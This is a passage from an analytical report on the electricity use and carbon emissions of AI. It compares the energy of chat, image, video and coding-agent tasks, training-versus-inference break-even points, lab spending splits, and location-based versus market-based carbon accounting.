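The IEA's range of hundreds or thousands of times the energy of simple text covers video generation, reasoning and agents together. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, reports the underlying figures, which cover only GPUs. A medium-length text answer takes 0.05 Wh and a long one 0.3 Wh, while reasoning and agent tasks take from several to tens of watt-hours. The IEA's report gives no figures for images or video. Ritchie uses 50 Wh for an agent request, which is 1,000 times the energy of a medium-length answer but only about 170 times that of a long one. The contrast is similar in Kauf's IEA slides, *Powering the Digital Economy* (2026), where the scale for text ends at 0.4 Wh and the scale for agents at 60 Wh.

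Bahi's database fills some of the gaps. For each task, it takes the median of the most relevant estimates, adjusted where necessary to include the whole server and the building's overhead but exclude idle machines.

| Task | Central value (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Compared with a short answer | Estimates used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 | 7 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3.6 times | 3 |
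| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 8.5 times | 3 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 times | 10 |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 360 times | 3 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 440 times | 1 |

These values support the IEA's factor of "hundreds" for video and agents. For reasoning alone, these values and the bench tests better support a factor of 10 to 30. The evidence is thinner than it appears in the table, because nine of the ten reasoning estimates come from one modelling study and the agent value comes from one person's records.

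The range for video is wide because the settings matter as much as the model. Image and video generators start from random noise and clean it up in repeated steps, running the whole network at each one. More steps, higher resolution and more frames all increase energy use. Chung and colleagues measured between 7 and 322 Wh of GPU energy per clip, with the highest value for a model that produced 129 frames at 720p, well below cinema quality. Among image generators, one with 1.5 billion parameters used more energy than another with 8.1 billion, largely because it ran 50 steps instead of 28.

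For coding agents, the 2026 figures come mostly from users' logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, records the tokens in every call to the model, and researchers multiply them by an assumed energy per token. Couch's median session made 24 calls and used an estimated 41 Wh. *The real energy use of agentic AI*, by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather in The Climate Brink, analyses eight weeks of heavier use. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls and used an estimated 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt. Bahi's value for an agent task comes from this analysis.

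Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, studied one engineer's use of Claude Code over ten weeks, which comprised 752 tasks. They applied two methods to the same records and got 9.9 kWh from one and 248 kWh from the other, or roughly 13 and 330 Wh per task. Dividing each estimate by its tokens makes the disagreement easier to see:

| Estimate | Tokens | Energy | Wh per million tokens |
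|---|---|---|---|
| Vartziotis and colleagues, output only | 0.99 billion | 9.9 kWh | 10 |
| The Climate Brink | 3.2 billion | 170 kWh | 53 |
| Couch, median session | 0.59 million | 41 Wh | 69 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, with re-reading | 0.99 billion | 248 kWh | 250 |

The estimates differ mainly because they account for re-reading differently. An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and the service retrieves stored results for the parts it has already processed. Retrieved tokens made up about 95% of the total in both long records. Couch and Hausfather assumed that a retrieved token takes a tenth of the energy of a new one, because Anthropic charges a tenth of the price for it. The method that gave 9.9 kWh ignores input. The one that gave 248 kWh estimates the energy of reading the stored results from memory for every new token, and this step accounts for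 about 90% of the computing energy. Nobody has checked either method against a meter for such long conversations, and Vartziotis and colleagues place their higher estimate at or near the top of the plausible range. Until a provider publishes measurements, an estimate for a commercial coding agent should allow for error by a factor of about ten.

The logs can also give the wrong token count. Claude Code writes several lines for one response and repeats the token count on each, so adding up every line more than doubled Hausfather's total. Logs can also undercount. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main log recorded only a tenth of the tokens used by helper agents, although correcting this raised the energy estimate by just 5%.

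Researchers have directly measured the energy used by small agents that run on a user's own machine. *AgentStop* (2026) reports 3 Wh for a failed attempt at a software repair task, which could involve 50 to 60 calls to the model, and 0.35 Wh for a failed attempt at a web research question. The coding model had only 3 billion active parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest commercial models. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared simple and complex set-ups on software tasks and found that energy use generally rose with complexity. The simplest set-up used the least energy in 11 of 15 combinations of task and hardware, and the most complex did so in none.

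### Signs of a bad figure

Energy figures are hard to compare when it is unclear what they include. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain how the figure was obtained. It is plausible because independent estimates are close to it, but readers cannot tell whether it covers only accelerators. If it does, the full amount would be nearly 0.6 Wh.

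Energy use also depends on the age of the model. Google's median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year before. The often-quoted figure of 3 Wh per ChatGPT query dates from 2023 and assumes no batching. Newer estimates can also rely on old assumptions. Couch's 2026 figures for Claude Code use an energy per token that Epoch AI's work implies for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

Some estimates treat a chip's or server's maximum power rating as its actual consumption. In the server example above, using 10.2 kW instead of 7.1 kW would raise the result from 0.36 to 0.51 Wh per answer. This overestimate can partly offset the energy missed by a measurement boundary that is too narrow, so a reasonable total does not prove that the calculation was sound.

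An average over unlike tasks is most misleading when someone applies it to a different mix of uses. Bahi gives the example of a day with 20 short answers, three reasoning answers, a chat about a long document, two images and one agent task. Together they use 176 Wh, and the agent task accounts for 85% of it. The average is 6.5 Wh per task, which is 19 times what a short answer uses and 1/23 of what the agent task uses.

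## Multiplying by use and comparing deployment with research

The number of uses in a period is often harder to find than the energy of one use. A developer can measure a server's energy use, but outsiders rarely know how many requests the server answers in a year, and companies publish these counts when they choose to.

### Choosing the multiplier

The right multiplier depends on what triggers the computation. A chatbot computes when someone sends a prompt, so the estimate depends on the number of users and how many prompts each one sends. A security camera running a detection model computes for as long as it is on, even when there is nothing to detect, so the estimate depends on the number of cameras and their hours of operation. A photo service that labels every uploaded picture computes once per picture, so the estimate depends on the number of uploads rather than views.

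Each case has its own form of the calculation:

deployment energy = people × uses per person × energy per use

deployment energy = devices × hours switched on × power

deployment energy = items × passes per item × energy per pass

If 10,000 cameras each use 5 watts to run the model all year, they use 438 MWh in total, however many people walk past. The photo service shows why the third formula includes passes. If it receives 100 million pictures a day and uses 0.0003 Wh on each, it uses 30 kWh a day. When it adopts a better model, a single pass over an archive of 100 billion old pictures takes 30 MWh, as much as 1,000 days of new uploads.

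Users are easy to miscount because companies report registered accounts, monthly users or weekly users, and few of these people use the service every day. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), which is based on OpenAI's own records, reports that about 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. That is 2.6 billion messages a day, or 3.7 for each weekly user. Assuming that each of them sends 20 messages a day, as a keen user does, would make the total more than five times too high.

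For some services, the number of tokens is a better multiplier than the number of users. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, attributes 79% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to charges for consumption and 21% to subscriptions. Much of that consumption comes from other companies' software, which can call the model thousands of times without anyone typing.

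### The break-even point

The break-even point is the number of uses at which deployment has consumed as much energy as research. At that point, energy per use times the number of uses equals research energy, so:

break-even uses = research energy ÷ energy per use

break-even days = break-even uses ÷ uses per day

The final training run in the earlier example used 123 GWh, and Google's median Gemini prompt used 0.24 Wh, so the run used as much energy as about 512 billion such prompts. A service handling 10 billion of these prompts a day would use 2.4 GWh a day and exceed the energy used by the final run in about 51 days.

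If the whole research stage used ten times as much energy as the final run, break-even would come after 512 days. With the multiple of six or seven suggested earlier for a large language model, it would take 308 to 359 days. Either period could be longer than the model's life. Between early 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI released or announced models including GPT-4o, several reasoning models and GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. In the tenfold case, a company that replaced its model after six months would have used 437 GWh on deployment, about a third of the energy it used on research.

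Ten billion prompts a day is also a high estimate for one chatbot. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra. At the 2025 rate of 3.7 messages per user per day, a billion users would send 3.7 billion messages a day. The table covers different numbers of prompts and different amounts of energy per prompt.

| Daily use | Deployment energy per day | Days to pass the final run | Time to pass a research stage ten times as large |
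|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion prompts at 0.24 Wh | 2.4 GWh | 51 | 512 days |
| 3.7 billion prompts at 0.24 Wh | 0.89 GWh | 139 | 3.8 years |
| 1 billion prompts at 0.24 Wh | 0.24 GWh | 512 | 14 years |
| 10 billion prompts at a mean of 0.7 Wh | 7 GWh | 18 | 176 days |
| 10 billion requests, of which 1% are agent tasks at 150 Wh | 17.4 GWh | 7 | 71 days |

The fourth row uses the mean from Microsoft's researchers instead of Google's median, which cuts the time by nearly two thirds. The last row matters most for current services. One agent task in every hundred requests raises daily energy use sevenfold. But the figure of 150 Wh per agent task could be wrong by a factor of ten. At 15 Wh, the service would use 3.9 GWh a day, and its total energy use would pass that of the larger research stage in 317 days.

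All these rows hold the number of uses and the energy per use constant, and neither stays constant for long. If use grows by a steady percentage, the time to break-even is

days = ln(1 + g × N ÷ u) ÷ g

where N is the number of break-even uses, u is the number of uses on the first day and g is the daily growth rate. A service that starts at 1 billion prompts a day and doubles every 180 days passes the final run after 283 days instead of 512.

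Falling energy per use has the opposite effect and can prevent break-even altogether. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given task has fallen tenfold each year in recent years. If it kept falling steadily at that rate, the service with 10 billion prompts a day would use 2.4 GWh on its first day but only 0.24 GWh a day a year later. Its total deployment energy would pass the energy used in the final run after 62 days, but it would never exceed 380 GWh and so would never pass a research stage of 1,230 GWh. In practice, developers achieve part of the decline by replacing the model with a more efficient one, which has a research stage of its own.

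Researchers first calculated break-even points from measurements on much smaller models. In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2024) studied versions of BLOOM, a family of open language models released in 2022. They added the energy used for the main training and for fine-tuning, then divided the total by the measured energy of one inference.

| Model | Training and fine-tuning | Energy per inference | Break-even point |
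|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMz, 7 billion parameters | 59.3 MWh | 0.10 Wh | 593 million uses |
| BLOOMz, 3 billion | 28.9 MWh | 0.073 Wh | 396 million |
| BLOOMz, 1 billion | 18.1 MWh | 0.062 Wh | 292 million |
| BLOOMz, 560 million | 11.0 MWh | 0.054 Wh | 205 million |

These counts are historical, and they are too low as a guide even for small models. They leave out the experiments done before the final training. The largest model also used only twice as much energy per inference as one with a thirteenth of its parameters, which suggests that running the test machine used much of the energy. A busy server could use several times less energy per inference, which would raise the break-even point in proportion.

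The frontier example needs 865 times as many uses as the largest BLOOMz model for deployment energy to match training energy. Its final training run took about 2,100 times as much energy, while a prompt takes only 2.4 times as much as a BLOOMz inference. Training energy has therefore grown much faster than the energy of a simple answer, so the number of users has had to grow too for deployment to catch up.

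### What companies spend on each

A company that starts its next model before it has finished releasing the last one has no single break-even date, so comparing its research and deployment within the same year is more useful. Nobody has published that comparison of energy use for a current frontier developer. The available evidence consists of older energy figures from two large internet companies and newer spending figures from AI laboratories.

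Google's figures are the best of the older set because they measure energy. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson et al., 2022) covers one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each time, inference accounted for about three fifths of Google's machine learning energy use and training for two fifths. The figures include research and development as well as finished products.

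*Sustainable AI* (Wu et al., 2021) reports a different measure, the power capacity of AI machines, which Facebook (now Meta) divided roughly 10:20:70 between experimentation, training and inference. Inference caused about 65% of the operating emissions of a language model used for translation, but only about half for the models that choose posts and advertisements. The company had to keep retraining those models as people's behaviour changed, so their training grew along with their use.

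AI laboratories show a different pattern. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 spending at about $5 billion for research and training compute and $1.8 billion for inference. For Anthropic in 2025, it gives $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion. The $2.7 billion is an estimate based on a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that the cost of serving customers was 60% of $4.5 billion in revenue. Both companies' figures became public through news reports and include projections.

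Reports on Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 don't settle how its computing spending that year was split between deployment and research. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of the year the company spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. The second figure cannot be right as described, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts all of the company's computing in those six months at $8.945 billion. Sacra's figures support that total, since $18.808 billion for nine months minus $9.863 billion for the third quarter leaves exactly the same amount. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research budget, including salaries.

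Subtraction gives a rough split instead. If all of the $2.4 billion paid for computing, it was 27% of the total, and $6.5 billion remained for everything else. The $2.4 billion is about 15% of revenue, which fits the margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. But the $6.5 billion may not all be research. It could include the cost of answering free users, which a company can book under marketing, and of its own staff's use of its models. Some of the $2.4 billion may also have paid for things other than computing.

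Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose 135% in a year, which implies that it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, or 44% of that period's $2.3 billion in computing spending. Revenue then grew fourteenfold, while the share spent on serving customers fell from 44% to 27%. Rapid growth in use does not guarantee that deployment takes a growing share of computing spending, because a company with more revenue can also afford more research.

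| Company and period | What the figures measure | Research and training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019–2021 | Energy | 40% | 60% |
| Meta, 2021 | Power capacity | 30% | 70% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 74% | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Spending | 60% | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Spending | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | Spending | 95% | 5% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Spending, by subtraction | 73% or less | about 27% |

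The laboratories' figures leave out a large amount of inference that other companies run. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its Copilot assistant and its cloud customers, and OpenAI does not pay for that computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting it would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, with 50% as an upper bound. It also estimates that Anthropic's total would rise by roughly 25% if it included the computing cloud companies use to serve Claude.

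Adding a quarter to OpenAI's 2024 total, all of it inference, raises the inference share from 26% to 41%, and adding half raises it to 51%. Anthropic's share would rise to 52% for 2025 and 41% for the first half of 2026. The 25% estimate describes the end of 2025, so applying it to other periods is rough. Even so, research and deployment look much closer to equal for these two companies than in the raw spending figures, and deployment is far from being several times as large as research.

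### The origin of "80–90% inference"

Many articles state that inference accounts for 80% to 90% of AI's computing or energy. In most of them, the range can be traced to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, the 2021 paper in which Patterson and colleagues corrected the five-cars estimate. The paper reports that Nvidia had put inference at 80–90% of the machine learning workload, and that Amazon's cloud business had put it at 90% of demand for machine learning in the cloud.

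Both statements date from 2019, and both come from companies with inference hardware to sell. Nvidia's appeared in a trade news report about Amazon renting out a new Nvidia chip for inference, and Amazon's appeared in its announcement of servers with an inference chip it designed. Neither company published a method, and "workload" and "demand" are not measures of energy. The figure of 90% of costs, which Desislavov and colleagues cited from an Amazon talk, is a similar claim.

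Repeated citation has since made the evidence look broader than it is. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* cites Patterson and colleagues next to Desislavov and colleagues. Both rely on what sellers of computing said about their customers, but a reader would take them for two independent findings.

The range may have been accurate for those customers. A retailer that rents machines to run a finished model does little research, so nearly all of its computing is inference. But the range may not hold for the whole industry. When Patterson's team measured Google's machine learning energy a year later, it found that inference used 60%, even though Google was already serving machine learning to billions of people.

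Using 80–90% as an energy share is therefore risky, particularly for estimating deployment energy from research energy or the reverse. If research used 100 GWh, a 90% inference share would put deployment at 900 GWh. Google's 60% would put it at 150 GWh, and the 27% from Anthropic's accounts would put it at 37 GWh.

### Why the shares differ

Google and Meta had mature products in 2021. Their models ranked search results, translated text and selected advertisements for billions of existing users, and each model was small by present standards. The AI laboratories, by contrast, spend money on research for models that will earn revenue a year or two later. Inference has the smallest share at the youngest businesses. Epoch AI lists revenue of $27 million for Z.ai, whose inference share was 5%, and $53 million for MiniMax, whose share was 21%. Anthropic's 40% in 2025 fits a pattern of inference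 share rising with revenue, but its share was lower in 2026, so revenue alone does not determine the split.

The measures differ as well. Meta reported power capacity, the amount of electricity its machines could draw, which counts a machine that sits idle at night the same as one that trains around the clock. Anthropic's figures are for spending, which depends on prices. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the company's spending on computing at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so the third-quarter figure of $9.9 billion was a rise of 76%. Energy use almost certainly rose by less. In its amended prospectus, the company attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term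 compute* (Rijo, 2026). The short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than the same capacity under long contracts, according to the same passage, which is also quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic did not publish the price difference. If short-term capacity cost twice as much, the $5.0 billion bought only what $2.5 billion would have bought under a long contract, and the quarter's spending overstated its computing by about a third. It is also unclear what the extra machines were used for. If they served customers, spending overstates inference's share of the energy, and if they were used for research, spending understates it.

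The laboratories also have only a minority of the industry's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta had about another 15%. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, companies running open models, and work on images, biology and robotics. Much of that is probably inference, though nobody has measured the share.

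These shares allow a rough test of the 80–90% figure for the world as a whole. If the five frontier developers had 45% of computing power and used 40% of it for inference, their inference would be 18% of the world total. The rest of the industry would have to contribute another 62% to reach 80%, but it would have only 55%. The assumptions most favourable to the claim are that the frontier developers have 35% of computing power and split it evenly between research and inference. Even then, everyone else would have to use 96% of their computing power for inference to reach 80%.

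If the rest of the industry instead resembles Meta in 2021, with 70% inference, the first set of assumptions puts inference's share worldwide at about 57%. This is a share of computing power, and an energy estimate would also have to account for how heavily each group uses its chips and how old they are. Still, 57% is a reasonable middle value, and it agrees with the IEA that inference is now the larger part. The IEA's word "decisively" is harder to justify, as is the statement in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that inference has become the dominant burden. The figures better support the conclusion of *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* that inference "can rival or exceed" training over a model's life.

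The balance may also move towards research. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if the two leading companies started with 20% of the total and kept growing a third faster than the rest, they would double their share in two and a half years. As their share grows, the way they divide computing between research and customers will increasingly determine the global split.

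### When researchers use models to do research

The comparison assumes that research and inference are different activities, but developers increasingly do research by running finished models. An engineer at an AI company may ask a coding agent to write a training program, launch 50 experiments and analyse the results. Running the agent is inference, as it would be for any customer, but the purpose is to build the next model.

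Some inference has long been part of model development. A model writes answers for scoring during reinforcement learning, and developers also use one model to write training text for another. Both outputs go straight into a training run, and few people would hesitate to count this inference as research. Coding agents are harder to classify because the same service, on the same servers, may handle both an employee's experiment and a customer's website.

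Purpose is the better guide for the break-even calculation. Energy belongs in the research stage of an unreleased model if the output helps to create that model, even when the work runs on the current one. Work for any other purpose, including scientific research, is deployment. Sacra describes a September 2026 case in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens over 21 hours to search biological data. This counts as deployment because it does not help to train Claude. At the 10 to 250 Wh per million tokens that the coding-agent estimates imply, the search used between 2 and 53 kWh.

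Anyone who estimates deployment energy from a company's total token count has to subtract employees' tokens first, or they will count that energy twice when they add research. The correction could be large. If a tenth of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 had gone to its own staff's use of Claude, inference would have made up about 37% of the company's computing, compared with 27% for serving customers alone. Where nobody outside the company can separate the two, it is better to report internal use on its own line than to include it in either total.

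Internal use is growing too fast for an old correction to be reliable. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Prices are an uncertain guide to energy, since part of the growth could come from switching to more expensive models. Monthly doubling cannot continue for long, since it would mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year, but after only six months of such growth, an estimate of internal use made at the start would be 64 times too low.

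## Converting electricity into carbon emissions

The same amount of electricity can cause ten times the emissions in one country that it causes in another. An estimate therefore needs a carbon intensity that fits the place, plus a share of the emissions from making the hardware:

emissions = electricity × carbon intensity + share of embodied emissions

Using one terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity causes 50,000 tonnes of emissions at a carbon intensity of 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 700,000 tonnes at 700 grams. Real grids cover most of this range. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) gives averages of 58 grams for France and 582 for China. People disagree about which intensity to use in the calculation.

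### Location-based and market-based accounting

Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, which sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what a company emits itself, for instance by burning gas. Scope 2 comes from generating the electricity and heat it buys, and scope 3 from its suppliers and customers. The GHG Protocol's 2015 guidance requires companies to calculate scope 2 by two methods, as its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains. The location-based method uses the average emissions intensity of the local grid, and the market-based method uses the company's electricity contracts. Google's two intensities for Gemini come from these two methods.

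For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the two methods gave 15.1 million and 2.8 million tonnes in 2025. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, which covers the data behind Google's 2026 environmental report, breaks both totals down by region:

| Region | Location-based (million tonnes) | Market-based (million tonnes) | Reduction from contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 11.67 | 0.78 | 93% |
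| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1.10 | 0.13 | 88% |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.01 | 89% |
| Asia-Pacific | 2.25 | 1.88 | 16% |
| World | 15.15 | 2.82 | 81% |

Dividing emissions by Alphabet's total energy use of 44 TWh gives roughly 345 grams per kilowatt-hour by the location-based method and 65 by the market-based one. Elsworth and colleagues report 366 and 135 grams for 2023. The grids that supply Google became only slightly cleaner in those two years, while its market-based intensity halved.

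Market-based and location-based emissions can move in opposite directions. Google's electricity demand rose 37% in 2025 while its electricity-related emissions fell 3%, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). The 3% fall is in market-based emissions. The average carbon intensity of the grids supplying Google was about the same as in 2024, so its location-based emissions must have risen roughly as fast as demand.

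Critics consider the market-based figure misleading. Ressel, of the non-profit Kairos Fellowship, told Computer Weekly that an earlier 12% decrease Google reported relied on clean energy bought elsewhere to "obscure real emissions". Defenders answer that contracts pay for new power plants, which the location-based method does not account for. A company that finances a wind farm has the same location-based intensity as a neighbour that does not. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) lists 12 gigawatts of new clean energy contracts in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined.

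Market-based figures can also count the same clean electricity twice. If one company has bought the output of a wind farm, other customers on that grid should use a "residual mix" that leaves the farm out. Ernst & Young note that comprehensive figures for this mix exist only for Europe. Elsewhere, a second company that uses the grid average may therefore claim part of the same output.

The location-based method is the safer default for estimating a particular model's emissions because it depends on where the computers are rather than on who holds the certificates. A market-based figure, labeled as such, can accompany it.

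### Matching clean power by the year or by the hour

Alphabet reports that it obtained renewable electricity equal to 100% of its consumption in 2025. This figure is an annual total across all its operations, so surplus solar power at noon can make up for electricity used at night, and a surplus in one region can make up for a shortfall in another. Google also compares clean supply with consumption hour by hour. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) puts the carbon-free share of its data centres' electricity at 65% for 2025 and 66% for 2024. In Asia-Pacific the share was only 13%, partly because Singapore, Taiwan and Japan have little land for solar and wind farms.

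Annual and hourly matching can give very different emissions for the same site. Suppose a data centre uses 1 TWh evenly over the year and buys 1 TWh of solar power, but hour by hour the solar power covers only 40% of its use. Its market-based emissions are zero with annual matching, but with hourly matching the other 600 GWh count at the grid's carbon intensity, which adds up to 240,000 tonnes of CO2 at 400 grams per kWh.

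The GHG Protocol has proposed requiring large organisations to match their electricity use, hour by hour, with purchased power that could plausibly reach them. Its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports that 22% of the 909 respondents who rated the hourly requirement supported it and 70% opposed it. Among supporters, 96% said it would better reflect how grids work, for example by ending claims to use solar power at night. Many also expected it to raise demand for storage and for plants that can run at any hour. Among opponents, 87% feared that fewer companies would buy clean power at all, 86% objected to the cost and paperwork, and 71% doubted it would make the figures much more accurate.

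These percentages partly reflect who would pay. Only 12% of companies were in favour, while academics and non-profit groups split almost evenly. Support was highest, at 81%, among data and software providers, who could sell the tools for hourly accounting, but only 21 of them answered. A few respondents raised the more basic objection that the proposal does not require the clean power to come from new plants, so a company could match its electricity use in every hour with power from an old hydroelectric dam and add no clean electricity to the grid.

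In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board asked for further work on several market-based approaches, and Trellis reports that a consultation draft is due in the second quarter of 2027. Separately, Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that the SBTi, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, will require major electricity users to disclose how well their clean power matches their use by the hour. Google began using hourly certificates in 2025, according to Trellis.

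### Average and marginal intensity

The methods above share out the emissions of existing power plants. They cannot predict how emissions will change when a new data centre adds demand. That change depends on the marginal intensity, which is the emissions per unit of electricity from the plants that raise their output in response.

If a grid gets 80% of its electricity from nuclear and hydroelectric plants and 20% from gas plants that emit 450 grams per kilowatt-hour, its average intensity is 90 grams. When the nuclear and hydroelectric plants already run at full output, gas supplies every extra kilowatt-hour, so a small increase in demand would cause five times the emissions calculated from the average.

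Some respondents to the consultation recommended marginal accounting for judging electricity purchases. A few wanted it to replace the market-based method, and others wanted companies to report it as an additional figure. Its drawback is that analysts can't measure marginal emissions directly and have to model what would have happened without the extra demand. The result also depends on the period considered. In the first year, a data centre may cause existing gas plants to run longer, while over a decade it may lead to new plants of any kind.

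Average intensity is better for working out how much of last year's emissions to assign to a model. Someone deciding where to build a data centre, or whether to run a job, needs the marginal intensity, even if the available estimate is rough.

### Which computing can move

Training doesn't have to respond to users in real time, so a developer can run it in another country, or save its progress and pause when the grid's electricity is most carbon-intensive. The 123 GWh run from the earlier example would cause 45,500 tonnes of emissions at the American average of about 370 grams per kilowatt-hour and 7,100 tonnes at the French average.

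A chatbot has to respond to each message within seconds. The operator can send some requests to a region with cleaner electricity, but only if it has spare chips there, and the busiest hours still depend on users' daily schedules.

Pausing a training run is expensive because the chips sit idle. An H100 costs $1.50 to $3 an hour at the rental prices Epoch AI used for OpenAI's chips. In that hour, the chip and its share of the server and building use about 1.5 kWh of electricity, which costs 12 cents at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A developer who pauses for six hours a day loses a quarter of the chip time, which is worth far more than the electricity. Choosing a cleaner site is cheaper because the chips can run all day, but developers short of power may take whatever site can supply it first.

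Respondents to the GHG Protocol disagreed about whether such moves reduce emissions. Part of the problem is the difference between average and marginal intensity. If a training run in France leaves less French electricity for export, and neighbouring countries burn more gas as a result, total emissions fall by less than the averages suggest. An annual average also does not show any benefit from moving work to a cleaner hour. Elsworth and colleagues use annual averages for Gemini, so their carbon figure would not change if Google ran the same prompts at noon instead of midnight.

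Developers have no such choice when the model runs on a phone or in a car. For phones and electric cars, the carbon intensity is that of the grid where the owner charges them. In a petrol car, the engine generates the computer's electricity from fuel. The developer's contracts for clean power normally don't cover any of this electricity. An estimate for devices in several countries needs an average of the grids' intensities, weighted by the share of electricity from each. If 60% of the electricity comes from China's grid and 40% from France's, the intensity is 0.6 × 582 + 0.4 × 58, or 372 grams per kilowatt-hour.

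### How clean data centre power is

The highest published carbon intensity for large American data centres, 545 grams per kilowatt-hour, is probably an overestimate. It comes from *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), which studied 403 very large sites between May 2024 and April 2025. The study assigned each site to its balancing authority, the organisation that keeps supply and demand equal within a region, and assumed that the site drew on every power plant in the region in proportion to the plant's yearly output. The resulting average was 48% above the national average of 370.

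That result does not fit the study's own fuel mix. Fossil fuels supplied 54% of the electricity (38% from gas and 15% from coal). If nuclear and renewable power count as zero, the fossil plants would have to emit about 1,010 grams per kilowatt-hour on average to reach 545 overall. That rate is typical of coal, but most of the fossil electricity came from gas. At rough rates of 420 grams for gas and 1,000 for coal, the mix would give about 315 grams, which is below the national average.

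The team's 2024 study of 2,132 data centres also found a carbon intensity 48% above average, but it has a similar mismatch. It used much the same method, so it is not independent confirmation.

Ostrovsky estimates that data centres got roughly 60% of their energy from non-renewable sources in 2020 and 65% in 2026, compared with 57% for the American grid. The non-renewable share apparently excludes nuclear power, since fossil fuels and nuclear together supply about three quarters of American electricity. These figures would make data centres slightly dirtier than average, although Ostrovsky adds the caution "if that's right". The non-renewable share is not enough to calculate emissions, because coal emits more than twice as much carbon per kilowatt-hour as gas. For an American data centre, the national average carbon intensity of 370 grams per kilowatt-hour is a reasonable starting point,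 but the local grid's figure is better if the location is known.

### Gas plants at the data centre

Ostrovsky attributes the rise since 2020 to gas turbines. Developers who cannot get a grid connection soon enough install their own turbines, as xAI did in Memphis. An estimate for such a site should use the turbines' emissions, not the local grid's carbon intensity. If Grok 4's final training run of 310 GWh had relied entirely on gas power at 450 grams per kilowatt-hour, it would have caused about 140,000 tonnes of emissions.

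The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Using satellite tracking, it found that only about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building. These sites need 30% to 70% more generating equipment than their demand suggests, because they have to meet sudden swings and keep running when a turbine fails. Gas turbines are in short supply, so on-site power may not be faster than waiting for the grid.

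If 15 to 27 gigawatts is the installed capacity, the sites could support about 9 to 21 gigawatts of demand after allowing for extra equipment. Running at that level all year, they would use roughly 77 to 182 TWh. At 450 grams per kilowatt-hour, their carbon emissions would be roughly 35 to 82 million tonnes.

Emissions from turbines that a company operates count as scope 1, so scope 2 figures exclude them. Alphabet's scope 1 emissions were 86,100 tonnes in 2025. Even if all of that had come from gas turbines, they would have supplied less than 0.2 TWh of the 44 TWh the company used.

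### Sharing out embodied emissions

Manufacturers cause most of a server's embodied emissions before anyone switches it on, but the server then works for years. The usual approach divides those emissions by the hours of useful work:

embodied emissions per busy hour = embodied emissions ÷ (years in use × 8,760 × share of time busy)

If an eight-chip H100 server has embodied emissions of 10 tonnes, lasts five years and is busy 80% of the time, each busy hour accounts for 285 grams of those emissions. The 300-token answer from the earlier example uses the equivalent of the whole server for 0.15 seconds, so its share is 0.012 grams. The training run's 80 million chip-hours equal 10 million server-hours and account for 2,850 tonnes. If the owner replaced the server after three years, both shares would be two thirds larger.

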